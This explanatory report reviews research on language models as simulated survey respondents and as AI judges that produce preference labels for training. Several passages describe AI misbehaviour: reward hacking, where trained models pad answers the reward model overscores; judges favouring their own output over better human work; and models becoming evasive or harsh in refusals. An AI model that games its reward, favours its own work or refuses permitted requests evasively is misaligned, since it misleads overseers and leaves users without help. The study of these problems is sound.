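
Designers who use identities only to get a wide range of reactions, for example when looking for problems with a new app, don't need demographic labels. Personas with random biographical details, such as having a cat named George, produced at least as wide a range from most of the models, and star signs or personality types sometimes did too. These alternatives also avoid answers like the one GPT-4 gave as a Black woman, which opened with "Hey girl!", whereas its answer as a White man opened with "Hey buddy".

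### Does training have to flatten people?

The argument that training causes flattening is weaker than the one about misportrayal. The standard training loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

−Σ p log q,

where p is how often each possible continuation of a text really occurs and q is the probability the model gives it. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group's members express one view and 30 per cent another. A model that gives these views probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 has a loss of 0.61. If it exaggerates the majority to 0.95 and 0.05, the loss rises to 0.93. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares, so it does not reward a model for dropping the minority.

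Preference training, which comes later, is a likelier cause of flattening. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest this for the GPT models, whose answers were especially uniform. Preference training cannot be the whole explanation, because Wizard Vicuna's answers also varied less than people's, even though its makers had removed moralising answers from its training examples. But if it contributes, developers may be able to reduce flattening without abandoning the way they train language models. Misportrayal is harder to fix, because training longer on a text with no stated author does not reveal who wrote it.

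### Averages

Ivetta and colleagues asked whether a simulated poll is at least better than a very small real one. They took 15 questions on economic views and wellbeing from the World Values Survey, an international study, and used six models, three of them with open weights, to simulate respondents in Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. The prompts were in Spanish, Mandarin or English. They compared each model's average answer to each question with the human average, and the two differed significantly in 85 of the 90 comparisons.

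Large samples can make even small differences statistically significant, so the researchers also compared the synthetic average with the answers of people drawn at random from the survey. One person's answer was closer to the true average than the synthetic average was in 47.5 per cent of cases. The average of two people was closer in 60.8 per cent, that of 16 people in more than 86 per cent and that of 128 people in 97.6 per cent. By this measure, the synthetic average was more accurate than one random respondent but less accurate than the average of two.

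The models probably came close on some questions and missed others badly. If answers followed a normal curve and every synthetic average were equally far off, a random sample of 16 people would come closer than the models about 99 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was lower. Real small samples are rarely random, but most of the unrepresentative groups that Ivetta and colleagues tried also did better than the models. Even three upper-class people with only a primary education came closer more often than not.

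Part of the error may come from asking a model for one answer at a time instead of the probability of each answer. Chen and colleagues tried both methods, with different questions from the same survey. They compared the simulated and real distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Single answers gave scores from 0.23 to 0.38. Asking for probabilities lowered the scores to between 0.037 and 0.046 for three of the four models, while the smallest model mostly failed to produce usable output. On American attitudes, the scores with probabilities were as low as 0.011.

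Wang, Shan and Ku also used probabilities, but they calculated them from the models' weights instead of asking for them in words, and their averages were far worse. Even when their open-weight models received eight of each respondent's earlier answers, matching the real distribution would have meant moving between 22 and 51 per cent of the simulated answers to other options. For a simple regression trained on other people's answers to the same questions, the figure was only about 2 per cent. A good average in one study is therefore weak evidence that another model, or another way of extracting answers, will also produce one.

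### Individuals

A simulated person should at least be more informative than a table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. Chen and colleagues built such a table from half of their respondents and tested it on the other half. On the American questions, the table was correct 58.9 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched it, and a logistic regression reached 62.2 per cent. On the World Values Survey, the table was correct about 39 per cent of the time, and the models were 11 to 22 points less accurate.

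The models also lost on the World Values Survey when Chen and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. Many of the survey's questions use ten-point scales, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for predicting 7 when the person answered 8. Irrelevant details of the prompt also changed the predictions. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10 per cent of the predictions on American attitudes, whereas running the same prompt twice changed only 1 to 3 per cent.

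The table requires real answers to the question, which a company testing a new idea does not have. Chen and colleagues have therefore shown that persona prompts add nothing to existing data on a question, but not that they are useless when no such data exist.

### Relations between answers

Psychologists usually combine many survey answers into scales and study how the scales relate, so a simulation that gets each answer roughly right may still mislead them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested this with a survey that asked 263 Lithuanian employees 68 questions about change at work, their engagement and their performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, which included age, education, role and years in the job.

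The simulated employees used too narrow a range of answers. Across all the questions, a real person's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a simulated person's, mostly because the models rarely chose the extreme options. The simulated answers were also too coherent. Real employees distinguish between, say, doing their assigned tasks well and helping colleagues, but the models tended to portray an employee as good or bad at everything. By a standard test, 67 per cent of pairs of scales in the simulated data overlapped too much to count as separate, compared with 33 per cent in the real data.

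This coherence exaggerated the relations that the survey was meant to measure. Among real employees, positive attitudes to change went with more engagement, which in turn went with better performance, an indirect effect of 0.16. Nearly all the models reproduced the direction of this effect, but the typical model's answers gave an effect of 0.42. For seven other chains of this kind, the real data showed no detectable effect, but the typical model's answers showed a significant effect in two of the seven. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė pooled the answers from all the models, the number rose to four, although with thousands of pooled answers even a tiny effect becomes significant.

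The researchers also changed one fact at a time in the simulated employees' profiles. Making an employee a manager, or adding a university degree, changed the answers by about as much as real managers and graduates differ from other people. Changing the employee's sex shifted the answers by 0.06 of a standard deviation, though men and women in the real sample did not differ significantly. This is poor evidence that the models relied on a stereotype, because the real sample was too small to detect a difference of that size, and the models' answers may even be accurate.

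Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five tests into a score from 0 to 1. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89 against the full sample, and the best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical procedure that copies the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between them, scored 0.82 without a language model. It used only the answers of the other 163 employees. Like Chen and colleagues' table, it needs real answers to the same questions, so it can't be used for a new questionnaire.

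### Choices with several parts

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between two options that differ in several ways, such as two immigrants with different skills, languages and countries of origin. Because the features vary at random, researchers can estimate how much each one affects an option's chance of being chosen. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) simulated the respondents of six published political experiments. Each simulated person had a real respondent's demographics and, as far as the records allowed, saw the same pairs as that respondent.

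One of the tests that Hung and colleagues used is too easy. It compares how often each feature appeared among the options that people chose and among those that models chose, and it found close agreement for all five models in all 13 versions of the experiments. But if half of the candidates on offer are women, roughly half of the chosen ones will be too, whoever does the choosing. If people chose women 60 per cent of the time, a program that chose at random would be only 0.07 away from them on the distance measure used, well within the limit of 0.3.

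The simulations usually got the direction of a feature's effect right, so they often showed which features people liked. They were much less reliable on the size of the effects. In a group of well-known conjoint experiments, a typical feature changed an option's chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points, and the simulations' typical error was often larger than that. They were even worse at predicting how effects varied between kinds of respondent. No model predicted individual choices well enough to meet the standard that Hung and colleagues set in advance. All six experiments are published, so the models may have learned some of the results in training, which would make the simulations look more accurate than they are.

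### Differences between groups

Studies seem to disagree on whether models understate or exaggerate differences between groups. Wang, Shan and Ku examined more than 2,500 differences of at least five points found in two real surveys, and the simulated differences were typically about a fifth as large. Chen and colleagues found that with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real one on American attitudes and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. A company relying on the model would have identified the wrong group in half of the American cases and 72 per cent of the World Values Survey cases.

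Both findings can be true, because a model can miss many real differences between groups and still invent others. Wang, Shan and Ku looked only at differences that exist among real people, while Chen and colleagues also counted differences that appeared only among simulated people. For example, when asked whether governments or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points and simulated ones by 74.

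The results also depend on how researchers extract answers from the model. Suppose that 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another support a policy. A model that gives each person the most likely answer for their group will report 100 and 0 per cent support, turning a gap of 10 points into one of 100. If the model instead gives probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent, and the researcher averages them, the gap shrinks to 2 points. Wang, Shan and Ku averaged probabilities, while Chen and colleagues' main figures come from single answers. But Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration when they asked for probabilities, so the difference in method explains only part of the conflict between the findings.

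When answers vary less within groups, the differences between groups can look more important. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the total variation in answers that lies between groups. If everyone in a group gives the same answer, that share rises even when the group averages don't change. Pew Research Center reports that in its own and others' experiments, AI estimates also stereotyped groups, understated disagreement, and represented Republicans' views less well than Democrats'.

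### Which personal details matter

Wang, Shan and Ku tested whether the differences a model produces between groups come from respondents' earlier answers or from their demographic profiles. They gave each model one respondent's earlier answers together with the demographic profile of another respondent chosen at random. In the real survey, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those on $30,000 to $50,000 to own shares, bonds or funds outside a pension. Among the simulated respondents, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income in the profile, and 2 points when they grouped them by the income of the person who had given the earlier answers.

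This undermines the common practice of validating simulated respondents by checking that they reproduce known differences between groups. A model can pass that check by giving a typical answer for each group label, while making almost no use of the other information it was given about the person.

How much the demographic profile helps depends on what the simulated answers are used for. Adding it to the eight earlier answers reduced the error in individual predictions by 3 per cent in one survey and 1 per cent in the other. A random stranger's profile improved the population estimates about as much as the person's own. The correct profile did matter for comparing groups. In the survey on inequality, the typical model reproduced 41.8 per cent of the real differences between groups with the correct profile, 22.6 per cent with no profile and 11.6 per cent with a stranger's. Leaving one fact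 out of the profile mainly damaged comparisons based on that fact, so a designer who wants to compare religious groups has to tell the model people's religion.

The comparison may still be wrong. The models reproduced 76 per cent of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 per cent of the differences in their attitudes. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven open-weight models showed atheists as more likely to say so. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. A regression given the same information reproduced 77 per cent of the differences in attitudes, so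 the models failed to use information they had.

### Newer and larger models

Several of these studies tested models that are now well out of date. They also give some evidence on whether better models make better respondents.

| Study | Models | Did newer or larger models do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, and the 7B versions of Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored | No; the GPT models gave especially uniform answers |
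| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Usually better at guessing individuals, but no less prone to exaggerate group differences |
| Hung and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No model was consistently best |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not consistently; Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.74 and its predecessor 0.79 |
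| Wang, Shan and Ku | 11 open-weight models, GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes; larger models reproduced more of the real group differences |

Hung and colleagues avoided the most advanced models, partly because of cost and partly because long reasoning may be unlike the quick choices people make in a survey. More reasoning does not reliably help. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė increased it for six models, three improved and three got worse. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, upgrading to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and extra data did not reliably improve accuracy and left an error of 11.3 points on immigration.

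Wang, Shan and Ku tested the newest models and found the most encouraging results. In each of five model families, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences on inequality than the smaller one. GPT-6.1 Terra also seemed to use more of the information it was given about each person than the open-weight models did. A stranger's profile improved its population estimates only a third as much as the correct profile, whereas the two profiles helped the open-weight models about equally. The best models still reproduced only about 60 per cent of the differences, compared with 82 per cent for the regression.

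### Errors that better models could remove

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* distinguishes technical limitations, which engineers can address, from conceptual ones. Most of the errors above look technical. A language model need not avoid the ends of a scale, change its answer when the options are reordered, or place atheists where Catholics should be. The regression's success shows that the data contain the right pattern, and fine-tuning on real answers is an obvious way to teach it to the model. Prompting alone may not be enough, since Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that neither a warning about bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap.

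Other errors come from how the model's answers are chosen. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who fit a demographic description would answer yes to a question. A model that gives each of them the most likely answer is right about 60 per cent of them, but it makes the group look unanimous. If it instead answers yes for a random 60 per cent, the split is right, but it is right about only 52 per cent of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A better model faces the same choice, because the description doesn't contain whatever separates the people who said yes from those who said no. Asking the model for probabilities prevents the false unanimity, but predicting individuals more accurately takes more information about them, such as an interview, which has to be collected from the real people.

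Misportrayal falls between the two kinds. Developers could reduce it by training on text whose authors have described themselves, but they would first have to collect that text from the people concerned.

New questions are the hardest problem for simulated respondents, and they are what most customers want to ask. Every comparison in this section used questions that real people had already answered. Wang, Shan and Ku expect models to rely even more on demographic labels when a question is less like those the person has answered before, and Verasight's twins did worst on newer and less familiar topics. A company can test its twins on last year's survey, but a good result is only indirect evidence of how well they will predict answers about a new product.

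## AI feedback in place of human raters

An AI judge has a narrower task than a simulated survey respondent because it only has to choose between responses, usually without playing a particular person. But developers use its choices to train models that may answer millions of people, so its errors can do more damage than a wrong figure in a market report.

### From a written standard to a trained model

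Suppose a delivery company wants to train a customer-service assistant. For each complaint, the assistant writes two replies. An AI judge reads the complaint, both replies and a written standard, and chooses one reply. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of such a standard, which says that a good response should be "courteous, clear, and concise", address the customer's concern directly, offer helpful information or a solution, and keep a positive tone. The company collects thousands of the judge's choices, fits a reward model to them, and trains the assistant to write replies that score higher.

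No customer takes part in the rating. A customer whose medicine is three days late might prefer a blunt admission of fault, but the company has instructed the AI judge to rate replies with a positive tone higher.

A judge can also give a probability for each response instead of just choosing one. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) labelled the two responses 1 and 2 and measured how likely the judge was to write each number next. Language models, especially small ones, tend to favour a response because of its position, so the researchers then swapped the responses and averaged the two results.

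The formula given earlier for turning scores into probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. If responses A and B have scores a and b, another way to write it is

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing. If a share p of the choices between A and B favour A, the difference that fits them best is

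a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)).

With human feedback, p is the probability that a human rater prefers A. AI feedback replaces this with the probability that the AI judge prefers A and leaves the other steps unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The resulting scores don't show whose choices produced them.

Training can turn a small difference between people and the judge into a large one. Suppose 60 per cent of customers prefer a blunt apology to a cheerful reply, while the judge gives the apology a probability of 45 per cent. The customers' choices put the apology 0.41 points ahead, and the judge's put it 0.20 points behind. In an idealised version of the last step, training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from where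 it started. With β at 0.1 and two replies that start out equally likely, an assistant trained on the customers' choices apologises bluntly 98 per cent of the time. One trained on the judge's does so 12 per cent of the time. (Even the first assistant does little for the 40 per cent who liked the cheerful reply.)

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported the first language model trained with AI feedback in this way. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, had previously paid crowdworkers to decide which of two responses was more harmful. The researchers wanted to replace those decisions with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

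The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. They told it to criticise its own response according to a written principle and then rewrite it. They repeated this several times, then trained a new model on the rewritten responses. In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of responses, and a judge chose the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The judge in the main version was a language model trained only on ordinary text and guided by a few worked examples. It supplied 182,831 comparisons about harm, while human raters still supplied 135,296 about helpfulness. The researchers trained one reward model on both sets.

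The researchers who wrote the principles replaced crowdworkers in deciding what counts as harmless, but their principles left a lot open. One was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", which doesn't settle whether such a person would explain lock-picking to someone who claims to be locked out. The judge model's answer came from patterns in its training text, whose writers had never considered the question. A language model also wrote 140,335 of the 182,831 harmful requests, and so partly determined which situations were judged.

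Bai and colleagues kept control by watching the results. Models trained for too long became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusing or overreacting, and the behaviour seemed to improve. In Coyne's terms, the AI judge was extending the researchers' own judgment. Bai and colleagues described the principles as ad hoc choices for research and thought a wider group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

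Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation and found the constitutional model more harmless than one trained on human labels about harm. But the researchers had told them to prefer an explanation to an evasive refusal when two responses were equally harmless. The human labels came from an earlier period, when crowdworkers simply picked the more harmful or more harmless response and often rewarded evasion. The human-feedback model was therefore trained on one standard and tested on another, whereas the researchers had designed the constitutional model to avoid evasion.

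So the test illustrates a practical advantage of AI feedback, but doesn't establish that a language model recognises harm better than people do. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasive answers, it could revise a page of principles and generate new labels, while the human labels still reflected the old instructions.

### Comparisons with human feedback

Lee and colleagues at Google ran a more direct comparison. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on existing human preference data, then trained matching versions on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators who took no part in the training judged the results.

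| Task and measure | Before preference training | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often evaluators preferred them to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: how often evaluators preferred it to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses that evaluators rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two models' responses directly, they preferred those from the model trained on AI feedback 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

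This is good evidence for substitution, because people chose the winner and could have preferred the model trained on human feedback. But it is evidence about what those evaluators liked, and neither they nor the original raters were a sample of the people a deployed assistant would affect.

The judge agreed with the original raters on 78 per cent of summary comparisons, but Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the original rater had been highly confident, which are probably easier. That makes the result less impressive than it looks beside the earlier estimate they cite, that human raters agree with one another 73 to 77 per cent of the time. Agreement was at most 69 per cent on helpfulness and 72 per cent on harmlessness. The judge therefore disagreed with the crowdworkers about harm in more than a quarter of cases, yet evaluators found the model trained on its labels more harmless.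 Perhaps the original labels contained many mistakes, or perhaps Google's evaluators had a different idea of harm from the crowdworkers.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether the comparisons were responsible for the gains. At the time, developers commonly trained a model to imitate responses from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with feedback from GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues found that the feedback usually helped, often by more than 10 percentage points. But training models to imitate GPT-4's own responses to the same requests, without feedback, worked as well or better. Adding GPT-4's feedback after that helped little or not at all. They found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

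They illustrate a possible reason with 100 imaginary responses ranked by quality. A weak model mostly writes responses around the 40th percentile, and a strong one around the 80th. A judge can only choose among the responses it receives, so if the weak model never writes an excellent answer, feedback cannot reward one. Training the weak model to imitate the strong one avoids this problem.

Each model in these experiments answered 805 test requests, and the AI that had supplied the training feedback, rather than a person, judged whether the model's answers were better than those of an older GPT-3 model. Sharma and colleagues point out that this should have favoured feedback, since the same AI was the judge in training and in the test. But it may also have favoured imitation, because a model that has learned to write like GPT-4 has an advantage when GPT-4 does the scoring. The study is strong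 evidence about which answers GPT-4 rates highly, but provides little evidence about which ones users would prefer.

Lee and colleagues also found that AI feedback can improve a model even when the judge is no larger than the model it trains. When the two were the same size, human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68 per cent of the time. In one test on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were identical, and evaluators preferred the trained version 66 per cent of the time. A model can evidently recognise some better answers that it doesn't reliably write.

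Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. People often find it hard to write a detailed, well-informed answer but easy to recognise one, so their comparisons can teach a model things that their own writing would not. A language model, by contrast, may need more computation to read and compare two long responses than to write one.

All these judges are now obsolete, and current ones probably apply a written standard more accurately. Recent surveys still describe a mix of human and AI feedback. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) call human feedback the dominant method for alignment (training models to follow people's intentions and values), but consider AI feedback much cheaper and comparable in performance. Liu and colleagues add that many systems keep some human supervision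 to maintain quality.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Comparing human raters with an AI judge by overall accuracy can be misleading. In an invented example, a developer collects 1,000 comparisons, each with one response that users would prefer. In 900 of them, one response is more accurate than the other. In the remaining 100, both are accurate, but one contains a lot of padding that users would dislike. The human raters, who are tired, choose wrongly a quarter of the time, at random. The AI judge makes few mistakes about accuracy but usually prefers padding.

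| Comparisons | Correct human choices | Correct AI choices |
|---|---|---|
| 900 about accuracy | 675 | 855 |
| 100 about padding | 75 | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 750 | 865 |

The AI judge picks the better response 86.5 per cent of the time, and the human raters only 75 per cent. But the human raters are right three times out of four on both kinds of comparison, accuracy and padding, so a reward model that fits their labels well will learn to score accurate responses higher and padded ones lower, while one that fits the judge's labels will learn to score padded responses higher. Collecting ten times as many labels would reduce the effect of the human errors, but not the judge's bias towards padding.

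A reward model can predict most labels correctly and still be a poor target for training. Liu and colleagues explain that training searches for responses that score highly, including kinds that were rare in the preference data. It is therefore likely to find responses that the reward model scores too highly, a problem known as reward hacking. For example, padding may appear in only a tenth of the original comparisons, but the assistant can add it to every answer.

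Human errors are not always random, however. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), the usual theory treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. Hired raters who share instructions don't fit that description, and some may not pay attention. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers often enough to make its earlier model evasive, and collecting more labels under the same instructions would not have helped. The advantage of human raters is that different people tend to make different mistakes, unless the developer has selected them for thinking alike.

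Asking one judge the same question repeatedly can even reduce its agreement with human raters. This happened when Lee and colleagues had their judge reason through each comparison several times and averaged the answers. Repeating the question with the responses in the opposite order works better, because a bias towards the first position then favours each response equally. There is no similar trick for a judge that prefers padded responses, since changing their order doesn't change which one is padded.

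Using several different models as judges may help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system that shows several strong models similar comparisons already labelled by people, collects a verdict from each, and merges the results. This can remove errors peculiar to one model but not errors the models share, and models trained on much the same text may share many.

Even one judge's errors may be consistent only for a particular form of question. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scoring each response separately with choosing between responses. The scores and choices conflicted in 60 per cent of comparisons, for both human and AI judges. A developer who switches from one method to the other may therefore get a different reward model, even with the same judge and standard.

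### Judges that favour their own output

AI raters consistently favour their own output, which matters especially when that output competes with human work. The research organisation Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so the problem evidently persists in stronger models.

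In ordinary preference training, one model writes both responses, so a judge's simple preference for that model's work doesn't favour either one. This bias matters more when the responses have different authors. Sharma and colleagues, for example, paired a response from the model in training with one from a stronger model, which in some experiments was also the judge. A judge may also favour a related model, or any response that resembles its own style.

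*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) uses a version of Meta's Llama 2 as the judge. The judge first answers the request itself, then criticises the other responses using its answer as a reference, and finally picks one under a principle as brief as "best for humanity". Models trained on these choices did better on standard benchmarks. But the method could penalise a response for including something important that the judge's own answer left out. Because the principle is so short, the judge's idea of what is best for humanity also has to come almost entirely from its training.

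Self-judging can be useful despite self-preference, as Lee and colleagues' result with identical models shows. But self-preference undermines tests in which an AI scores its own work or a related model's against a human's. A fairer test would use human evaluators who don't know who wrote what. If the claim is about affected people, the evaluators should come from that group.

### Sending some comparisons to people

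If an AI judge is right about most comparisons, a developer can reserve human labelling for the ones it gets wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o as the initial judge. Over several rounds, the method selected comparisons for people to label and retrained the reward model. Accuracy on test comparisons rose from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent on Anthropic's dialogue data and from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent on summaries. The number of comparisons people labelled was equal to 6 per cent of the full dataset for dialogue and 7 per cent for summaries.

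The method worked best when it used only a quarter of each dataset. The number of human labels was equal to about 24 and 28 per cent of the comparisons in that quarter, so people contributed more to the result than the headline figures suggest. The method still needed far less human labelling than having people label everything. The accuracy figures measure how well the reward model predicted preference labels, not whether users would prefer the model trained with it.

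The difficult part is choosing which comparisons to send to human raters. Sending only those where the judge has the least confidence can miss consistent errors, because the judge may make them with high confidence. In the padding example, it might give the padded response a probability of 90 per cent every time, and no person would see those cases. A developer who also sends a random sample has a chance of finding errors that nobody expected.

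Adding human labels to AI labels may not help. Lee and colleagues found that training on a mixture of the two brought no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work.

### Rubrics and published standards

AI feedback is now used for much more than pairwise comparisons. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers use rubrics to extend training from tasks a program can check, such as arithmetic, to tasks it can't, such as writing a tactful letter of condolence. A rubric is a list of criteria that an AI judge applies to each response.

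A rubric for questions about medicines might award five points for warning about a dangerous interaction, three for giving the right dose and two for plain language. An answer that gives the warning in plain language but omits the dose would score seven out of ten. Anyone reading the rubric can see that the designer values the warning more than plain language, and that mentioning a cheaper version of the drug earns nothing, although many patients might care about that most. The judge still has to decide what counts as plain language and for which readers.

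Laboratories also publish general standards for their models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance and added explanations of how models should use context. OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct a model.

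Under the Spec, care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. An AI judge could apply that standard to a message about a funeral only if it already knew something about how the mourners' community behaves. The more a standard relies on good judgment instead of detailed rules, the more its application depends on what the judge learned elsewhere. A model may also fall short of a published standard. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. The report likens the Spec to the approach of Anthropic, which still uses a written constitution to guide its models.

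### Can people contest a written standard?

Bai and colleagues argue that a developer must choose principles for a model, whether or not it states them. Human feedback typically involves tens of thousands of labels. Companies often keep these labels private, and nobody could work out their combined effect by reading them. A list of principles is short enough for an outsider to read and dispute. OpenAI makes a similar case in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), saying it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape.

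In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Spec with the previous version line by line. He thought most of the edits were improvements. But he objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases, which is a more specific objection than anyone could make to the choices of 135,296 crowdworkers.

Developers can publish the instructions they give human raters too, so this advantage isn't unique to AI feedback. But crowdworkers also apply standards of their own, which they may never put into words, and they move on to other jobs. An AI judge's choices also depend on unstated standards, which may matter more than the published ones. Lee and colleagues compared a prompt that simply asked which response was better with one that gave detailed instructions like those for human raters. The detailed prompt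 changed the judge's agreement with people by at most 1.3 percentage points, while replacing the largest judge with the smallest reduced agreement on summaries from 78 to 63 per cent. Two prompts can lead to different choices that match people's equally often, so these figures don't fully measure the instructions' effect. But they suggest that someone who reads only the instructions may miss most of what determines the labels.

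Developers could make the rest easier to contest by naming the judge and publishing its choices on a set of test cases, including the difficult ones that Mowshowitz found missing. If outsiders can use the same judge, they can also test the wording. A customer of the delivery company could replace "positive tone" with "frank tone", rerun the comparisons, and count how many choices change.

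## Whose preferences AI judges and reward models reproduce

A reward model turns comparisons into one set of scores for everyone, whether people or an AI judge labelled them. If people disagree about what makes a good response, those scores will suit some of them better than others. An AI judge may favour the same people that human raters would have favoured, or different people, and its overall agreement with human labels doesn't show which.

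### How much people disagree

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. Some conversations were about any topic the participant chose, and others were about their values or a subject that divides their community. Each participant rated the first responses of up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with their favourite model. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made a response good.

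The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this is chance, since even random samples of 100 people ranked the leading models quite differently. People also brought up different subjects, and a model may be better at some than others. But the disagreements persisted when people asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists, and they differed over which responses were good.

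Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 White Americans chose, the average American rated the chosen model higher than when 100 representative Americans chose, but non-White Americans were worse off. Even the most popular model was an American participant's favourite only 45 per cent of the time when competing with three others.

### Responses that are too alike

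If someone tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss", a religious user may want it to speak of faith, while a secular user may not. A developer who shows raters four secular responses will learn which of the four they like best, but not which raters would have preferred a response that speaks of faith.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, using two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked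 one of four responses to each. The researchers selected two responses to express opposite values and a third to balance them. The fourth was a language model's ordinary response.

People's choices spread in every direction in all five countries. Some of that spread must be chance, because each person's position on the two dimensions came from only about 14 choices. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, they all scored as secular and self-expressive. Only 41 per cent of the participants' scores fell in the region the models covered.

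Developers usually collect candidate responses by running a model several times on the same request and relying on random variation to make the responses differ. When Zhang and colleagues did this, a set of four included at least one response with traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. This is consistent with each response having about a 4 per cent chance of expressing them. At that rate, it would take 23 responses to raise the figure to 60 per cent, which is more than any rater would want to read.

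The researchers instead had the model write all four responses at once and told it that they should "represent diverse values". Each response then depends on the ones before it, so one secular response makes another less likely. This method, which they call negatively correlated sampling, raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30 to 53 per cent.

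To test whether this matters for training, the researchers used requests from PRISM to train Llama models to favour each end of the two dimensions. With ordinary candidate responses, the trained models expressed the intended values little more often than the original models did, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, the trained models won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons with the originals.

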